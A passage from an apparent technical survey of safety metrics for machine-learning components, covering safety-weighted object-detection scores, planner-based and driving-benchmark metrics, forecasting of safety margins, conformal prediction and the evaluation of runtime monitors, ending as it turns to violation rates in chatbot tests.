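Liao and colleagues made that comparison in a simulator. A car drives itself to a parking space, a pedestrian crosses in front of it, and an automatic brake applies full force whenever the detector reports an object within braking range. They varied the lighting and the pedestrian's type, speed and timing, and ran each of twelve detectors 100 times. They correlated the detectors' scores with their collision rates.

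The table shows correlations without their signs, so a value of 1 would mean that the twelve detectors lie exactly on a straight line. The 95% ranges come from the standard formula and assume twelve independent detectors.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Average USC | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

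The combined score did best, and USC alone did about as well as NDS. The combination may have done better because it covers two situations. In most runs, the detector found the pedestrian and the result depended on how well the box fitted. In others, it missed the pedestrian completely, which affects NDS but not USC.

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the four scores is uncertain, although a paired test could separate them somewhat better because all four come from the same detectors. The detectors were also far from independent. Two were ready-made camera detectors, and the other ten were retrained versions of PGD, five with a standard training objective and five with one that rewards covering the whole object. If the second five had both higher USC and fewer collisions, the correlation would mostly reflect a single difference between two training objectives.

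The scenario also favours USC. The brake responds to any nearby object, regardless of its type or motion, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the detector places a box close enough. Needless stops weren't counted, so a detector that reported phantom obstacles everywhere would have had an excellent collision rate.

Even so, NDS-USC has better evidence behind it than most safety-weighted scores. The evidence makes it reasonable to use the score to choose between versions of a camera detector for low-speed braking, but does not show whether the score works for motorways or for a different family of detectors.

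### Training a detector to protect the near side

USC reaches 1 as soon as a box meets the requirement, and then can't distinguish a good box from one that is far too large. Training works better with a measure that keeps changing. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, therefore adapted intersection over union so that the parts of an object nearest the car count most. Each point of the true box gets the weight

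weight = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

and the score is

EC-IoU = weighted shared area / (weighted true area + predicted area − shared area)

With α = 0 this is ordinary intersection over union, and a larger α weights the near side more heavily. If we ignore the truck's width and set α = 2, the box at 9 m scores 0.83 and the box at 11 m scores 0.71.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2 and to 0.078% with α = 4, the latter a drop of nearly 30%. NDS got slightly worse, falling from 52.4 to 51.5, so choosing by NDS would have favored the version with more collisions.

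This is an open-loop result, computed on recorded nuScenes data. A collision here means that the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user. The drop is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that crashes would fall by 30%, even in simulation.

EC-IoU can also reveal position errors that ordinary scores do not show. The same paper tested a lidar detector at an intersection in Garching, Germany, with and without data from roadside sensors. Adding the roadside data raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 when boxes were judged by ordinary intersection over union, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 when they were judged by EC-IoU. The combined system produced fewer false alarms but tended to place vehicles slightly too far from the car.

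### Urgency and severity

USC gives equal weight to a parked car in a side street and a cyclist in the car's path. EPSM, the score by Gamerdinger and colleagues that multiplies urgency by severity, does not. For a vehicle on a collision course, urgency depends on the time t in seconds until the collision:

urgency = 1 / (1 + e^(3(t − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Near misses and vehicles closing in from behind also count. A pedestrian walking at normal speed counts as fully urgent within 5 or 6 m, whatever their direction. Severity comes from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. For a pedestrian, the model uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age.

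Gamerdinger and colleagues calculate the object score for a scene where a car approaches an intersection and fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, as the collision gets closer, the object score drops from 0.74 to 0.04. F1, a standard score that combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car correctly detects most of the other vehicles throughout.

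EPSM also scores lane detection and adjusts the total score where object and lane detection interact. A missed car in the next lane does less harm if the system has located its own lane accurately, so EPSM raises the total slightly. It lowers the total if the system has misjudged its lane and the missed car is in the area it wrongly treats as its own lane.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an older score, first presented at a conference in 2020, that also accounts for how long the detector takes to find an object. One street scene received a safety score of 0. Every detection was correct and the detector found five of the nine objects, but it missed a cyclist on a possible collision course.

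The safety score also ranks detectors differently from mAP. On recordings from KITTI, another public driving dataset, Faster-RCNN scored higher than YOLOv3 on mAP (0.64 to 0.51) but lower on safety (0.46 to 0.48). On a simulated motorway, a third detector, RRC, found only 4% of the objects, the fewest of the three, but had the highest safety score, 0.19. Volk and colleagues say it found the most objects that could lead to a collision.

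Neither paper checks its score against collision rates. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors so that they could control which objects went undetected. Their experiments show that the score falls when a dangerous object is missed, as it was designed to, but they do not show that vehicles with higher-scoring detectors crash less often.

The verbal grades attached to the scores are partly subjective. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call it "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

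### Letting the planner decide what matters

All of these scores require someone to decide in advance which errors are dangerous. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* proposes using a planner to determine this instead. The planner predicts where the car will go over the next few seconds, once from the true objects and once from the detected ones. The score, called PKL, measures how much the two predictions differ, with 0 meaning no difference. Missing a car that wouldn't have affected the route doesn't raise the score. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection competition and found that it agreed only partly with mAP.

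PKL also agrees poorly with scores that weight objects by danger. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared PKL with a score that weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and the time to collision. Across 894 nuScenes scenes, the rank correlation was 0.32. It reached 0.60 in a test that deleted detections from scenes with at most four cars.

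At one intersection, the two scores ranked a pair of detectors in opposite orders. Rønnestad and colleagues then deleted the nearest and most relevant car, which was turning left just ahead of the vehicle, from one detector's output. That detector's PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31 because the planned path happened to move closer to the path planned for the true objects. Since PKL measures how much the plan changes, a harmless change can result in a worse PKL than a dangerous one.

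*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested the planner-based approach by connecting detectors to a planner called PlanT and letting it drive in simulation. An error metric based on the planner's path had a correlation of 0.78 with the closed-loop driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. The simpler mAP-based scores it was supposed to replace correlated more strongly, and NDS did better than plain mAP. This order might change with another planner, which might rely on different features of the objects.

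NDS also tracked collisions better than mAP in the car park simulation. This result held in two simulations with different tasks and different driving software, which makes it one of the firmer findings in this area. It is also easy to act on, because nuScenes results normally include both metrics.

### From planned paths to driving scores

The same question applies to the next step, the planned path. For years, researchers mainly evaluated it by its distance from the path a human driver took. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier studies that undermined this measure. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful link between this distance and closed-loop driving. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes using the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or traffic.

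The correlation of −0.36 that Wang and colleagues report for seven newer systems adds little to this. The ranks in their table give a correlation of −0.14, and leaving out the weakest system changes it to +0.37, which would mean that larger errors go with better driving.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks the path against a set of rules instead. It takes a planned path of 4 seconds, plays back the recorded traffic around it, and calculates

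score = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. TTC reflects the time to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a path that fails either outright scores zero. A safe, comfortable path with a progress value of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. A car that never moves still scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it passes the other checks.

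Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM results with closed-loop scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The opening section gave the rank correlation for the full NAVSIM score across eight systems, and the table adds those for four of its parts:

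| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.90 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.83 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0.45 |

The collision measure, NC, comes last partly because of a ceiling effect. All eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 on NC, and six of them score between 98.1 and 98.6, so tiny differences decide their ranks. Removing SafeDrive, which has the best NC, also raises the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. Small differences near the ceiling can still be important. The lowest score is 2.2 points short of perfect, more than four times the highest score's shortfall of 0.5.

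SafeDrive, the cautious system from the opening section, has the best values for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but it fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time.

Their own data don't fit that explanation very well. SafeDrive has a higher progress value (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), yet both beat it on the driving score. The eight driving scores also come from a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may still get stuck when other cars react to it, which NAVSIM cannot show because its traffic follows the recording. But driving scores can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same system, so chance could account for much of the 7-point gap between SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt.

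### A driving score is not a safety score

The larger problem is that the driving score can rank a system that crashes above one that stops safely. A system that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route gets 100 × 0.6 = 60 points. A system that stops safely halfway gets 50, the same as one that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route. Under the stricter version of the rules, each penalty for slow driving multiplies the score by 0.7, so two of them (0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.5).

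Developers have good reason to reward progress, but doing so means that a metric can correlate highly with the driving score without correlating highly with safety. Wang and colleagues looked for a simpler formula that predicts the driving score as well as NAVSIM's does. They found that NC × DAC × EP also reaches a correlation of 0.90, as does DAC × EP, which contains no information about collisions.

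For the same reason, the 0.45 doesn't show that NAVSIM's collision measure fails to predict collisions. Wang and colleagues compare the measure only with the driving score, not with the number of collisions in the closed-loop runs. They advise publishing the separate measures along with the total, which would help, especially if closed-loop benchmarks also published their separate measures, including collisions.

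### What simulation leaves unproven

A correlation found in one group of systems may not hold in another. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular pattern as data and computing power grew within one family of designs, but not between families. The car-park study is nearly a within-family comparison, since most of its detectors are versions of PGD, while the NAVSIM comparison mixes different networks, sensors and training data. An engineer deciding whether to release a new version of a detector can learn more from a within-family study, while one choosing between suppliers needs a comparison across different designs.

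The simulated collision rates are also much higher than anything acceptable on a road. If a detector gets through 100 runs without a collision, its true rate could still be about 3% per run. A score that distinguishes detectors with collision rates of 20% and 5% may not distinguish detectors with rates of one in a million and one in ten million, because the remaining failures could have different causes, such as an object missing from the simulation.

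None of the scores has a threshold for calling a detector safe, and Liao and colleagues leave finding one for deployment to future work. A threshold would also depend on the rest of the car, since a planner that keeps an extra 2 m from every obstacle can tolerate the box at 11 m, but one that keeps half a metre may not. Simulated cameras and pedestrians also differ from real ones, so checking any threshold would eventually require crash records from real roads.

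*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* fills these gaps by converting a better detection score directly into fewer crashes at an intersection where automated cars would have 5.48 collisions a year. It assumes a correlation of −0.8 between score and collisions, with the car-park results as a guide, and estimates that roadside sensors would cut the number to 2.67. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. The score it uses isn't one of the four from the car park, and a correlation doesn't establish that raising the score will lower collisions. The linear formula also breaks down for larger improvements. The roadside sensors improved the score by 7.5 points, and by the same formula an improvement of 15 points would leave the intersection with fewer than zero collisions a year.

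## Forecasting experiments: predicting a safety metric seconds ahead

Benchmark scores and simulated crashes help engineers choose a component before release. During operation, engineers also need to be warned of a violation while the system can still avoid it. Sharifi and colleagues tested whether a program could forecast the taxiing aircraft's margin 3 seconds ahead, the minimum time they allow for a person to take over.

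### How the forecast works

The program receives the margin over the past 9 seconds, the network's estimates of distance and heading over the same period, and details of the scenario, such as the time of day and cloud cover. It doesn't need the camera images or access to the network's internals, so a company that buys its network from a supplier can still use it.

The output is a probability distribution for the margin at each of the next 3 seconds. Suppose the middle of the distribution is at 2 m, 1.5 m and 1 m, and the cautious end is at 1.2 m, 0.4 m and −0.3 m. The cautious values would trigger a warning because the last one is below zero, but the middle values would not.

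Sharifi and colleagues compared four neural networks for forecasting. TFT (Temporal Fusion Transformer), MQCNN and Seq2Seq produce the whole forecast at once. DeepAR forecasts one second and then uses the result as an input for the next, so its errors can build up. It also can't use the taxiing network's estimates, only past margins and the scenario.

The first dataset contains 1,996 taxi runs in a flight simulator, with an average length of 200 seconds. In the test set, 52% of runs broke the distance limit and 22% broke the heading limit. The second dataset, from an earlier study of a simulated car that steers by camera, contains 175 driving episodes in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, with an average length of 17.5 seconds. Sharifi and colleagues trained and tested each model 30 times, and the results below are averages.

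### Rewarding cautious forecasts

An ordinary error measure treats a forecast that is half a metre too high like one that is half a metre too low. For a safety margin, the first error is worse because it can hide a violation. Quantile loss charges the two errors at different rates:

if the forecast margin is too high: loss = q × (forecast − actual)

if the forecast margin is too low: loss = (1 − q) × (actual − forecast)

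Suppose the actual margin is 1 m. With q = 0.5, forecasts of 1.5 m and 0.5 m both have a loss of 0.25. With q = 0.995, the forecast of 1.5 m has a loss of 0.4975 and the forecast of 0.5 m has a loss of 0.0025, about 1/200 as large.

A model that minimises this loss learns to forecast a particular point of the distribution. Raising the forecast a little costs 0.995 per metre whenever the actual margin lies below it, and saves 0.005 per metre whenever the actual margin lies above it. These balance when the actual margin falls below the forecast 0.5% of the time. The forecast at q = 0.995 is therefore a margin that the aircraft should match or exceed 99.5% of the time. (Sharifi and colleagues call it the 0.995 quantile because their metric has the opposite sign and rises with danger.)

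The warnings are judged by precision, the share of warnings that a violation follows, and recall, the share of violations that the program predicts. Using the cautious end of the predicted distribution instead of the middle raises recall but lowers precision. With TFT and the distance limit, this change cut missed violations from 729 to 17 but raised false alarms from 348 to 4,026.

### Two metrics from the same aircraft

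TFT was the best model overall at this horizon. Its results at the 0.995 quantile differ greatly between the two limits:

| | Distance from centreline | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.924 | 0.308 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Violations in the test data | about 49,000 | about 2,300 |
| Missed violations | 17 | 154 |
| False alarms | 4,026 | 4,809 |

(The numbers of violations follow from the other rows.) A pilot would find that more than two thirds of heading warnings were false, compared with one in thirteen distance warnings. The pilot might naturally conclude that the program is much worse at telling safe headings from unsafe ones than it is at telling safe distances from unsafe ones.

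Most of the gap in precision comes from how rare heading violations were. The two metrics produced similar numbers of false alarms, but the distance warnings also included 49,000 correct ones, and the heading warnings only about 2,100. If heading violations had been as common as distance violations, with the same recall and number of false alarms, the precision for heading would have been about 0.90.

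Heading is still harder to forecast. The program missed 6.8% of heading violations and 0.03% of distance violations, and these miss rates don't depend directly on how common violations are. TFT's scaled quantile loss at the median was also higher for heading, at 0.379 compared with 0.012 for distance. Sharifi and colleagues scale the loss by the size of the actual values to make metres and degrees roughly comparable. The scaling is crude, since it gives a lower loss to a metric whose values are often large, but it is unlikely to account for a thirtyfold difference.

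### How one score can hide 1,650 missed violations

Sharifi and colleagues combine precision and recall in a score called F3:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this is the same as

F3 = 10 × correct warnings / (10 × correct warnings + 9 × missed violations + false alarms)

so one missed violation costs as much as nine false alarms. The results for distance at the 0.995 quantile were:

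| Model | F3 | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.992 | 17 | 4,026 |
| MQCNN | 0.976 | 1,038 | 2,225 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.966 | 1,670 | 1,643 |
| DeepAR | 0.961 | 10 | 19,859 |

TFT and Seq2Seq have nearly equal F3 scores, but Seq2Seq missed about 100 times as many violations. There are so many correct warnings that they push every score towards 1. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

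The F3 ranking can also mislead. DeepAR comes last because it raised almost 20,000 false alarms, although it missed the fewest violations. Compared with Seq2Seq, it avoided one miss for every 11 extra false alarms. Seq2Seq ranks higher because F3 weights one miss as heavily as nine false alarms, but an engineer who would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss should prefer DeepAR. TFT is a safer choice than either, since it raised a fifth as many false alarms as DeepAR, and the difference between its 17 misses and DeepAR's 10 is within the variation between training runs.

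On the car data, TFT again had the highest F3, 0.927. It detected 98.5% of the violations with a precision of 0.605. There were only about 150 violations, so this result is less certain.

### Twelve seconds ahead

A longer warning would give the pilot more options, so Sharifi and colleagues also tested a 12-second horizon on the taxiing data. All four models found a smaller share of the distance violations than at 3 seconds. TFT's performance dropped more than DeepAR's, and DeepAR became the best model for both limits. Still, DeepAR's F3 at 12 seconds was lower than TFT's at 3 seconds. The two horizons are not fully comparable because a 12-second window is more likely to contain a violation, which tends to raise precision.

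DeepAR was also slower than the other models. It took about 10 milliseconds per forecast when it looked back over 36 seconds, and much longer with a longer history, while the others took about 2 milliseconds. Sharifi and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because they want the forecast to arrive before the controller issues its next command. Their concern makes sense for an automatic system that blocks bad commands, but a delay of a hundredth of a second wouldn't matter to a pilot with 12 seconds' warning. However, the timings were measured on data-centre processors, and an aircraft's own computer may be slower.

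### Does the experiment show that forecasting works?

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that forecasting a safety metric is effective for monitoring. Their results for distance are impressive, but several features of the experiment made forecasting easier than it would be at an airport.

A predicted violation counts as correct if the aircraft is over the limit at any time in the next 3 seconds, even if it is already over the limit. Many of the simulated aircraft taxied along an imaginary centreline and so stayed over the limit. The 49,000 distance violations come from about 1,040 runs, or 47 per run, compared with about 5 heading violations per run. A rule that predicts a violation whenever the aircraft is already over the limit would find many of the distance violations without forecasting anything. The pilot needs a warning before the first crossing, but the overall recall doesn't isolate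 those cases. The 17 misses may be a small or large share of first crossings, depending on how many there were.

Sharifi and colleagues split each run by time, so the same runs appear in both training and testing. In a 200-second run, they used the first 160 seconds for training and tuning and the last 40 for testing. This stops a model from learning from the future, but the test never includes a completely new run. Each run had a unique scenario, which was one of the inputs, so a model could partly learn how individual runs develop. For the car, a typical episode left only about 3.5 seconds for testing, barely longer than one forecast. Keeping whole runs out of training would make the test stricter and would probably give lower scores.

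The monitor needs the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline as well as the network's estimate. A simulator provides this exactly. For a real aircraft, Sharifi and colleagues suggest satellite positioning, and they argue that any proper requirement should be measurable. But a requirement that engineers can check with survey equipment after a trip may be impossible to check every second during one. An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by a few metres, which is too much for a 1 m margin. If the aircraft carried a receiver accurate enough for the monitor, the controller could also steer by it. The camera and network would then matter mainly when the receiver failed, which is also when the monitor would lose its most important input.

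The experiment doesn't establish how much the network's estimates help. DeepAR didn't use them, yet it missed almost no distance violations at 3 seconds and was the best model at 12 seconds. Running TFT with and without the estimates would measure their effect.

Half of the runs broke the distance limit, and violations this common are useful for training but far from normal operation. A monitor that predicts every violation and raises a false alarm at 5% of safe moments has a precision of 0.95 if half of all moments precede a violation. If only one in 1,000 does, its precision is 0.02, and 49 of every 50 warnings are false. Engineers should therefore recalculate precision for the expected rate of violations before they tell pilots how reliable the warnings are.

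Performance also varied with the weather. TFT's F3 for distance was lowest, at 0.952, on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. The comparison of models showed that a few points of F3 can correspond to many missed violations.

### What makes a metric forecastable

The distance margin is easy to forecast partly because it can't change quickly. At 5 m per second and within the 5-degree heading limit, the aircraft can drift outwards by at most 1.3 m in 3 seconds, so a margin of 2 m can't fall to zero within the forecast horizon.

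The forecaster can also anticipate changes in distance from the heading, which determines them. It has no equally good input for predicting changes in heading. One bad estimate from the network can make the controller steer sharply, and the heading may change by several degrees before the next reading.

The third ingredient is enough recorded violations. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that a large and varied collection is crucial, which is consistent with their forecasts being best for the metric with the most violations. But distance also changes more smoothly than heading, and the car data differ from the taxiing data in vehicle, simulator and run length. With only three cases, the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of an easier metric.

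These experiments favour metrics that change slowly and continuously, which may not be the ones that best track harm. For example, a car's distance from the centre of its lane is easy to forecast, but it contains no information about a pedestrian ahead.

### Time to collision jumps

Time to collision is closer to what matters on a road. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current motion:

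time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 2 m per second, the time to collision is 15 seconds. If a third car then cuts in 8 m ahead of it, travelling 4 m per second slower, the time to collision immediately drops to 2 seconds. The earlier values contain no sign of the cut-in, so a program that extrapolates from them can't predict the drop, however much data it has.

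The formula also gives large, unstable values when the gap is barely closing. A gap of 30 m gives 300 seconds at a closing speed of 0.1 m per second, but 60 seconds at 0.5 m per second. The measure is undefined when the gap is growing, so *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) calculates it only when the closing speed is above zero. Engineers can avoid the huge values by forecasting the reciprocal, closing speed divided by gap, which passes smoothly through zero. However, the reciprocal still jumps when the car cuts in, from 0.07 to 0.5.

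Missing values can distort a comparison between systems. *VLM-CASE* (2026) leaves out runs in which the car left its lane, because it then no longer faces the car in front. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well a car follows another. But a system that often leaves its lane could still have an excellent average time to collision, so readers need to see the lane departures alongside that average.

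Even without a jump, the assumption of constant motion limits how early time-to-collision becomes accurate. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) notes that the traditional measure becomes less reliable when vehicles suddenly change speed or lane. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) extends the measure to include sideways motion and the shape of a lorry with its trailer. In a simulated cut-in that ended in a sideswipe, the improved measure closely matched the true time to impact during the final 2 seconds, while an older two-dimensional measure gave 3 seconds when 2 remained. Those final 2 seconds are less than the 3 that Sharifi and colleagues allow for a person to take over.

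A forecaster could anticipate the jump by using signs outside the metric's own history. For example, a car about to cut in often drifts towards the lane line first, so its sideways position and speed could be useful inputs. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions directly instead of forecasting a metric. Its monitor estimates the risk of a collision within 3 seconds using signals from the whole driving system: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's own planned path, and its steering, throttle and brake commands.

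They tested it in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of safe frames, it found 15 percentage points more of the unsafe frames than the best alternative on a motorway and 24 points more in a city. Unlike precision, this false alarm rate doesn't depend on how common collisions are. But 5% is still high for a driver. At ten frames per second, it would mean a false alarm every 2 seconds on average, unless the system waits for several warnings in a row, which would use up some of its 3 seconds.

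Cheng and colleagues took the 3 seconds from studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, and they acknowledge that it may not be enough time to intervene. Their risk score can rank moments by danger, but it doesn't give the remaining margin in metres or seconds.

### Conformal prediction

Sharifi and colleagues' cautious forecast should fall below the actual margin 99.5% of the time, but this isn't guaranteed, because a neural network can underestimate the uncertainty in its forecasts. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that corrects a forecast using the errors of past forecasts, does provide such a guarantee.

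Suppose engineers set aside 99 complete taxi runs not used in training. On each run, they forecast the margin once, at a fixed time, and record the error, which is the forecast minus the actual margin. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and find that the 95th is 0.8 m. For the next run, they subtract 0.8 m from the forecast. If the forecast is 2 m, they can state that the actual margin will be at least 1.2 m, and statements made this way will be right at least 95% of the time.

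The reasoning is simple. If the new run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, with N past errors and an accepted error rate ε, the engineers use the error at position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The correction requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Errors from successive seconds of one run don't meet this condition, so the example uses one forecast per run. The forecaster can be poor and its errors can follow any distribution, but larger errors make the correction larger and the warnings less useful.

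The guarantee has three limits. It is an average over conditions, so if 5% of runs take place in fog, the statement could be right on 97% of clear runs and only 57% of foggy ones. It covers a single forecast, so a monitor that makes a new forecast every second has many chances to be wrong during a trip. Low error rates also require a lot of data. If k is larger than N, no past error is large enough, so an error rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 runs.

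Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied the method to flight testing, where pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. The pilot should abort before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. All the data came from a simulation that varied the aircraft's properties at random while the pilot pushed the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each.

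The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings, then checks whether the prediction is closer to past unsafe cases or past safe ones. It uses conformal prediction to set the alert threshold, calibrating on 50 unsafe runs to limit the share of unsafe runs without a timely alert to a chosen rate. With 50 runs, the lowest rate it can guarantee is one in 51, or about 2%.

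In 500 test runs for each of ten versions of the monitor, the share of missed violations stayed below the chosen rate, as the theory predicts. This was almost certain to happen because the test runs came from the same simulator as the calibration runs. The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms, so a monitor that sounded all the time would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues therefore measured how often the monitor stayed silent on safe runs, and it did so more often than most of the alternatives.

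The more general method beat every alternative except one, which forecasts the sideways acceleration and sounds an alert when the forecast passes a threshold, also set by conformal prediction. A version that used the current acceleration instead of a forecast did worse. Both results support forecasting the safety metric itself when engineers can write it down and measure it. The more general method is useful when they can't, for example when judging safety takes a long structural calculation. Both methods forecast 0.25 seconds ahead, which leaves a pilot very little time to respond.

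### When conditions change

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, and conditions can drift over months. In either case, old and new errors are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, experimented with a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet. Their method predicts the rest of the flight, calculates the requirement's robustness value (here the smallest margin above 60 feet), and subtracts a correction based on past errors. They calibrated it on 2,000 flights with random noise in the height, with a standard deviation of 3 feet, and tested it on flights where the standard deviation was 3.5 feet. The resulting lower bound was meant to hold on 80% of flights, but the ordinary method fell short of that after this small change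 in noise.

The robust version reached the target by assuming a limit on how much the conditions can change. The limit was 0.142, which means that no event's probability can change by more than 14.2 percentage points. To be right 80% of the time in the new conditions, the method then has to be right about 94.2% of the time in the old ones, so it uses a larger correction. If the limit were 20 points, the method would have to be right 100% of the time in the old conditions, which no finite correction could guarantee.

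This shifts the problem to choosing the limit. Zhao and colleagues could estimate it because they had created both sets of conditions, but they acknowledge that engineers often don't know the limit in advance. A limit that is too small makes the guarantee false, and one that is too large causes constant warnings.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different correction for a related task, learning temporal-logic rules that describe a system's behaviour. The method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, much as engineers can reweight test results to match an operational profile. It needs some data from the new conditions to estimate the weights, and no weighting can help with a condition absent from the calibration data.

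### Judging a monitor by what it prevents

Precision and recall describe warnings. What matters to passengers is what happens afterwards, and Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this:

- **Safety gain:** how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- **Residual hazard:** how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose learned component never makes a mistake.
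- **Availability cost:** how much of its task the system no longer completes because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, so you can calculate from them what share of that hazard the monitor removes. Engineers still have to decide how to score safety and task performance, and that choice can completely change the result.

In one of Guerin and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives towards a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. A monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke and sun glare, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

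| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three quarters of the errors with little downside by the first standard, but by the second it prevents half of the accidents and takes away 80% of the driving time. The loss is this large partly because a single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the simulation. Only about eight of the 53 simulations had an accident without the monitor, so "half" means roughly four, but the loss of driving time is too large to dismiss.

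False alarms can also be dangerous. Sharifi and colleagues treat them as an inconvenience, which is reasonable for an aircraft that can stop on a taxiway. But Guerin and colleagues describe a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor rejects a good landing spot and no other is available, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. Their monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on individual landing spots, but only about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed.

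A monitor can also seem useful merely because it rejects a lot. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its operating domain, another whether the image resembled the training images, and the third whether the network's internal activity looked normal. Together they cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311.

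The monitors halved the hazard by rejecting about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut the hazard to about 0.120. The third monitor alone was much more selective. It rejected 11% of images, and the network was wrong on 38% of those, almost twice its overall error rate. The comparison with random rejection is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the operating domain even if the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still raise too many false alarms for safety-critical use.

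Sharifi and colleagues' results can't yet provide these three measures for the taxiing aircraft. Their forecaster ran on recorded trips, so its warnings never changed where the aircraft went. Measuring its safety gain would require a closed-loop test in which a pilot or an automatic brake responds to each warning, including the false ones.

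## Language model tests: measuring and comparing violation rates

Engineers can measure how far an aircraft is from a centreline. There is no such distance for the requirement that a chatbot not give dangerous instructions, because the chatbot produces text and somebody has to decide whether each text breaks the rule. Testers therefore send the language model a set of prompts, have a judge (a person or another model) label each answer, and calculate

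violation rate = answers labelled as violations / all answers

If the judge labels 20 of 1,000 answers as violations, the violation rate is 2%. When the prompts are attempts to make the model misbehave, researchers usually call this rate the attack success rate.

The judge needs a written rule, such as the one Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*, a public benchmark of chatbots. An answer may describe a violent crime, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. For medical, legal, financial and election questions, the judge checks only whether the answer gives advice without a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. An answer that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine therefore passes if it includes a disclaimer, while the right dose without one fails. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it tracks harm poorly in this category. Ghosh and colleagues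 acknowledge that they didn't develop their hazard categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

### One attempt or a hundred

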